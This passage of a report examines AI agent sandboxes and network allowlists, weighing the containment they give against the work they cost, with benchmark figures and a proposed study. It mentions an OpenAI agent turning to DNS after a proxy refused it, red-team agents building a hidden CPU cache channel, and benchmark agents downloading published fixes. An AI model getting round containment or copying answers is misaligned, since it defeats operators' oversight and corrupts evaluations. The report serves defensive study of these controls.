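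OpenAI tested its outer layer in a similar way. According to *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), some tests started with an agent already outside its sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of its host machine. The testers then checked whether it could still reach the live internet, to test whether the outer layer depends on the inner ones.

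### What a passed test means

If a single test request reaches the outside server, the policy has failed. A blocked request is weaker evidence that the policy works, because it tests only one route, from one program, under one configuration.

Repeating the test can show how common a random fault could be. If the sandbox blocks the request in all of 300 randomly chosen launches, the company can be about 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than 1% of launches, because a 1% fault would escape 300 tests only about 5% of the time. But the calculation doesn't apply to an untested protocol. An agent can search for an open route, and if the rule leaves one open, it may fail every time the agent uses that route.

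Red-teaming can find routes that nobody thought to include in a fixed set of tests, but the results depend on the attackers' skill and effort. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's red-teaming agents worked on isolated copies of its infrastructure. Testing a copy can reveal design flaws and software bugs without attacking the real system. However, it won't reveal a setting that is wrong only in the real system, so operators also need to run the harmless refusal tests there.

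OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October after strengthening its containment, according to ETV Bharat. Later that month, Diario TI reported that outside evaluators had not verified all the fixes. The evaluators could test the September repair without attacking anything. They would look up an unapproved name from a training sandbox, first with one of the two new blocks turned off and then with the other, and see whether either query reached a name server they controlled.

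## What do the restrictions cost in finished work?

A network policy that blocks everything it should may also block things the agent needs. Defenders of broad access argue that a tight allowlist stops useful work, and that engineers who keep running into it will eventually turn it off, leaving them less protected than a looser list would. Defenders of tight allowlists answer that most tasks need very few destinations once the dependencies are installed.

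### Twelve agents under three policies

The most detailed measurements come from *Permission Denied*. Its team gave 12 coding agents the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line jobs such as compiling a program or configuring a server. Each agent, meaning a model together with the program that runs it, attempted every task three times under each of three policies:

- Control: the agent has administrator rights, an open network and a writable file system.
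- Non-root: the agent runs as an ordinary user, with the network and files still open.
- Strictest: a proxy allows only the 205 domains on the team's list, most of the file system becomes read-only, and the agent has no way to regain administrator rights.

Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they found out through ordinary error messages.

Under the strictest policy, all 12 agents finished fewer tasks and cost more to run. The success rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, while its cost rose by 21.4%. The success rate of xAI's Grok 4.5 fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. On the open network, Grok 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each cost about $46 for the full set of tasks. Under the strictest policy, Grok cost $123 and Sol $59, so a company that chose between them based on open-network results could pay much more than it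 expected.

Seven tasks became impossible under that policy. Six required the agent to write to a folder that was now read-only, and one required a file from Hugging Face, which was not on the list. The other 82 tasks had these average results:

| Outcome | Control | Non-root | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
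| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The agents rarely gave up when something was blocked. They built missing tools from source or substituted other data, which took time and money. The team ran GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, 100 times per policy on each of two tasks. The median cost roughly tripled on both, and the team attributes 97% of the increase to such workarounds. The success rate stayed at about 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

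### How much of the loss came from the network list?

The last step changes the network, the files and the agent's privileges together, so the paper cannot isolate the effect of the network list, and does not claim to. Removing administrator rights lowered the average by 5.6 points, and the last step lowered it by another 1.8. The network list therefore accounts for roughly 1.8 points at most, unless the other restrictions in that step helped the agents. Four of the 12 agents did slightly better under the strictest policy than as ordinary users, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

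That ceiling applies to a very broad list. The official solutions to 36 of the tasks use the network. Together they need 30 domains, nine of which are on the list. But the network rule alone made only one task impossible, because the approved hosts carried equivalents for everything else. For example, the list blocks the main package archive for R, a statistics language, but allows another host that carries many of the same packages. For one task, the team's own solution fetched a Hugging Face model from a storage address covered by `*.amazonaws.com`.

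The list reduced finished work so little partly because of the wildcards that a security reviewer would cut first. The payment company's two-host operational list offers no such substitutes, so it could reduce finished work much more if the image lacks something the agent needs.

The paper counts blocked actions, which are operations the environment refused, rather than policy violations. Under the strictest policy, 675 of the 2,051 runs with complete records had at least one. Network refusals occurred in 500 runs, privilege refusals in 283 and file refusals in 158. A blocked update check by a package installer counts the same as a blocked theft attempt, so the figures measure interference with the agents' work rather than misconduct. The paper also did not test how well the policies stop attacks, so its results can show how much finished work is lost under a policy, but not whether the protection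 justifies the loss.

### The same tasks with and without access

Researchers who compare open and closed networks directly have to stop agents from looking up the answers. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) first tested agents on published software faults with web access. The DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 trials, while the Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Among the scored DeepSeek and Qwen trials, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network.

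This apparent benefit of open access would disappear in ordinary work, because a company repairing a new fault has no published fix to download. Liu and Han discarded the results and reran the tasks with access to only the model endpoint and a package mirror.

Another way to estimate how much finished work the restrictions prevent is to look at what agents tried to reach when they had no internet. In *DoGBench*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can write software documentation. They reviewed 683 offline runs on items where no agent produced an acceptable change. Of these, 73 had blocked requests, and only 10 of those sought outside evidence that a correct answer required. This supports the case for tight allowlists, but the audit could count only the requests that agents made, and an agent that assumes it has no internet access may never try. In an earlier pilot with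 web access, 26 of 85 runs retrieved the published answer.

*EverydayBench* (2026) compared different kinds of web access on the same 25 everyday digital tasks. OpenAI's Codex passed 32% of them with web search alone and 32% when it could also operate a browser, with average quality scores of 77.4 and 78.4. This suggests that operating a browser added little to search, though 25 tasks are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. Both settings included search, so the result doesn't show that the agent could manage without the web.

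SplitBench is the closest test of narrow lists. Houlamy and colleagues ran two agents through 180 tasks, twice in the benchmarks' original setup and twice under SplitBench, where each task had its own domain list and the model provider's web search was off.

| Agent | Tasks passed, original setup | Tasks passed, SplitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 121 and 120 | 118 and 125 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 142 and 142 | 140 and 134 |

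The median attempt also took about as long in both setups. SplitBench changed the grading and discarded software installed outside the task's files, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the network restrictions either. Still, if the allowlists had seriously hindered the agents, the totals would probably have been noticeably worse. Preparing a separate list for each task need not be expensive, since AI agents converted each task to SplitBench, including its network settings, at a median cost of about $10.

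### What fewer permission prompts measure

Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer permission prompts relates to the time people spend supervising the agent, not to how much work it finishes. The company did not explain how it counted the prompts. The sandbox lets Claude Code run commands within fixed limits without asking for permission, which it otherwise does before most commands and file changes.

The figure therefore measures interruptions, not security. Removing every check would also cut prompts by 100%. Fewer prompts could improve security indirectly if people read the remaining ones more carefully.

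Two papers provide some evidence of the approval fatigue that Anthropic warns about. Of the 16 people in the user study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. According to the paper, some users accept that risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

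These findings support the claim that people switch off controls that get in their way. But both studies looked at repeated prompts, and a proxy with a fixed list can refuse a connection without asking anyone. An engineer might still bypass such a proxy after enough failed tasks, and neither study measured how often that happens.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated sessions in which each approval prompt made the user more likely to approve the next. Reducing the number of prompts helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered. Prompting the user is more important when an agent tries to contact an unknown host than when it tries to list a folder.

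### How exceptions widen a list

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that always-allow choices "silently widen the trusted surface", even though each exception to a list may be reasonable when somebody grants it.

Suppose the payment company starts with its two operational hosts and grants three exceptions a month. If no exception expires, the list has 38 entries after a year. If each expires after a month, the list stays at about five. Repeated requests also tempt the reviewer to approve a wildcard to end them.

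*Permission Denied* deliberately left 21 domains used by the official solutions off its allowlist, to avoid tailoring the list to the test. Adding them would have made one more task possible and probably avoided some workarounds. It would also have given all 89 tasks access to 21 more domains, including Hugging Face, where anyone can publish.

A long record of approvals is weak evidence that a host is safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A tool that turns frequent approvals into permanent rules could therefore permanently allow hosts that people approved only because they were tired. The same study notes that Codex and Copilot's command-line version distinguish a single approval from one that lasts for a session or longer. Single approval should be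 the default for a new host.

### Making a tight list cheaper

A refusal should arrive immediately and state its reason. In *Permission Denied*, the proxy returned only the error code 403, which can also come from the website itself. Runs with at least one network refusal had 10.5 on average, and the paper estimates that 62% of network refusals were repeat attempts to reach a destination already blocked in the same run. Some of these attempts came from installers that retry automatically, not from the model. There were no repeat attempts after file and privilege errors, which look final.

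A better message would tell the agent that policy blocks the host, that retrying won't help, and where to find an approved mirror or request an exception. Many programs display only the error code, so the agent program may have to pass the explanation to the model separately. The paper did not test such messages, but an operator could by counting retries before and after adding them. Even a clear refusal may not stop the agent. The OpenAI agent in September turned to DNS after the web proxy had refused it.

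Preparing the sandbox image in advance makes many network requests unnecessary. Liu and colleagues found 73 runs with blocked requests, and in 63 of them the agent did not need the network to produce a correct answer. Most of these requests were for setup or checking, such as installing dependencies or running a tool that tidies code. Liu and Han found that the coding agent OpenCode downloads its search program on first use, so two of the agent's tools fail offline. Installing the program in advance fixed them.

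An operator can often predict which tasks a policy will disrupt. *Permission Denied* replayed each task's official solution under the strictest policy. On the 50 tasks where that solution still worked, the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, the rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The payment company could replay a few past repairs under its draft allowlist and add whatever is missing to the image.

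Agents will still find some dependencies missing during a task, and the company's review process can handle these requests. The review has to be quick enough that engineers use it instead of disabling the sandbox. The policy also adds time that engineers spend waiting and reviewing. Task benchmarks don't measure this time or the burden on researchers that Adler describes.

### A comparison that would settle the dispute

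Researchers could measure how network limits affect the amount of work an agent finishes by running the same tasks under five network arrangements. The agent, its file permissions, its user rights and its time limit would stay the same.

| Arrangement | What the working agent can reach | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Open network | Any host | The baseline |
| Broad list | A vendor's preset | The cost of blocking the rest of the internet |
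| Narrow list | The few hosts that installation and the task need | The cost of trimming the preset |
| Separate stages | The model and the task's live services | The cost of removing access to package and code hosts after the build |
| Offline cache | Stored pages and packages, and simulated services | The cost of removing live connections |

Researchers should test the narrow allowlist twice, once with a bare image and once with a prepared one, because much of the dispute is about whether preparation makes up for missing hosts. The tasks should use unpublished faults so that no agent can download the answer. Some tasks should depend on recent information, and researchers should report those results separately, because averaging them with results from tasks that don't need the network would hide failures.

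Small samples won't settle the question, because agents often pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 447 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.2 points. With 45 tasks, no difference has an 80% chance of being detected. The number of tasks grows with the square of the precision required, so detecting a difference of 1.8 points, the upper limit from *Permission Denied*, would take roughly 3,700 tasks at the same level of noise. Repeating each task several times would reduce that number.

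Besides finished tasks, the researchers should record running costs, elapsed time and the minutes people spend handling prompts and exceptions. They should also measure protection, for instance by counting how often a harmless test package sends out a dummy secret under each arrangement.

Researchers would need a trial lasting several months, rather than a laboratory test, to learn whether people would keep the restrictions on. Different teams would work under different lists, and the researchers would record how each list grows and how often somebody disables the sandbox. If teams with a narrow list and prepared images left the sandbox on and finished nearly as much work as teams with an open network, the defenders of narrow lists would be right. But if the narrow-list teams disabled the sandbox far more often than teams with a broad list, the broad list might protect them better in practice,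 even though it blocks less.
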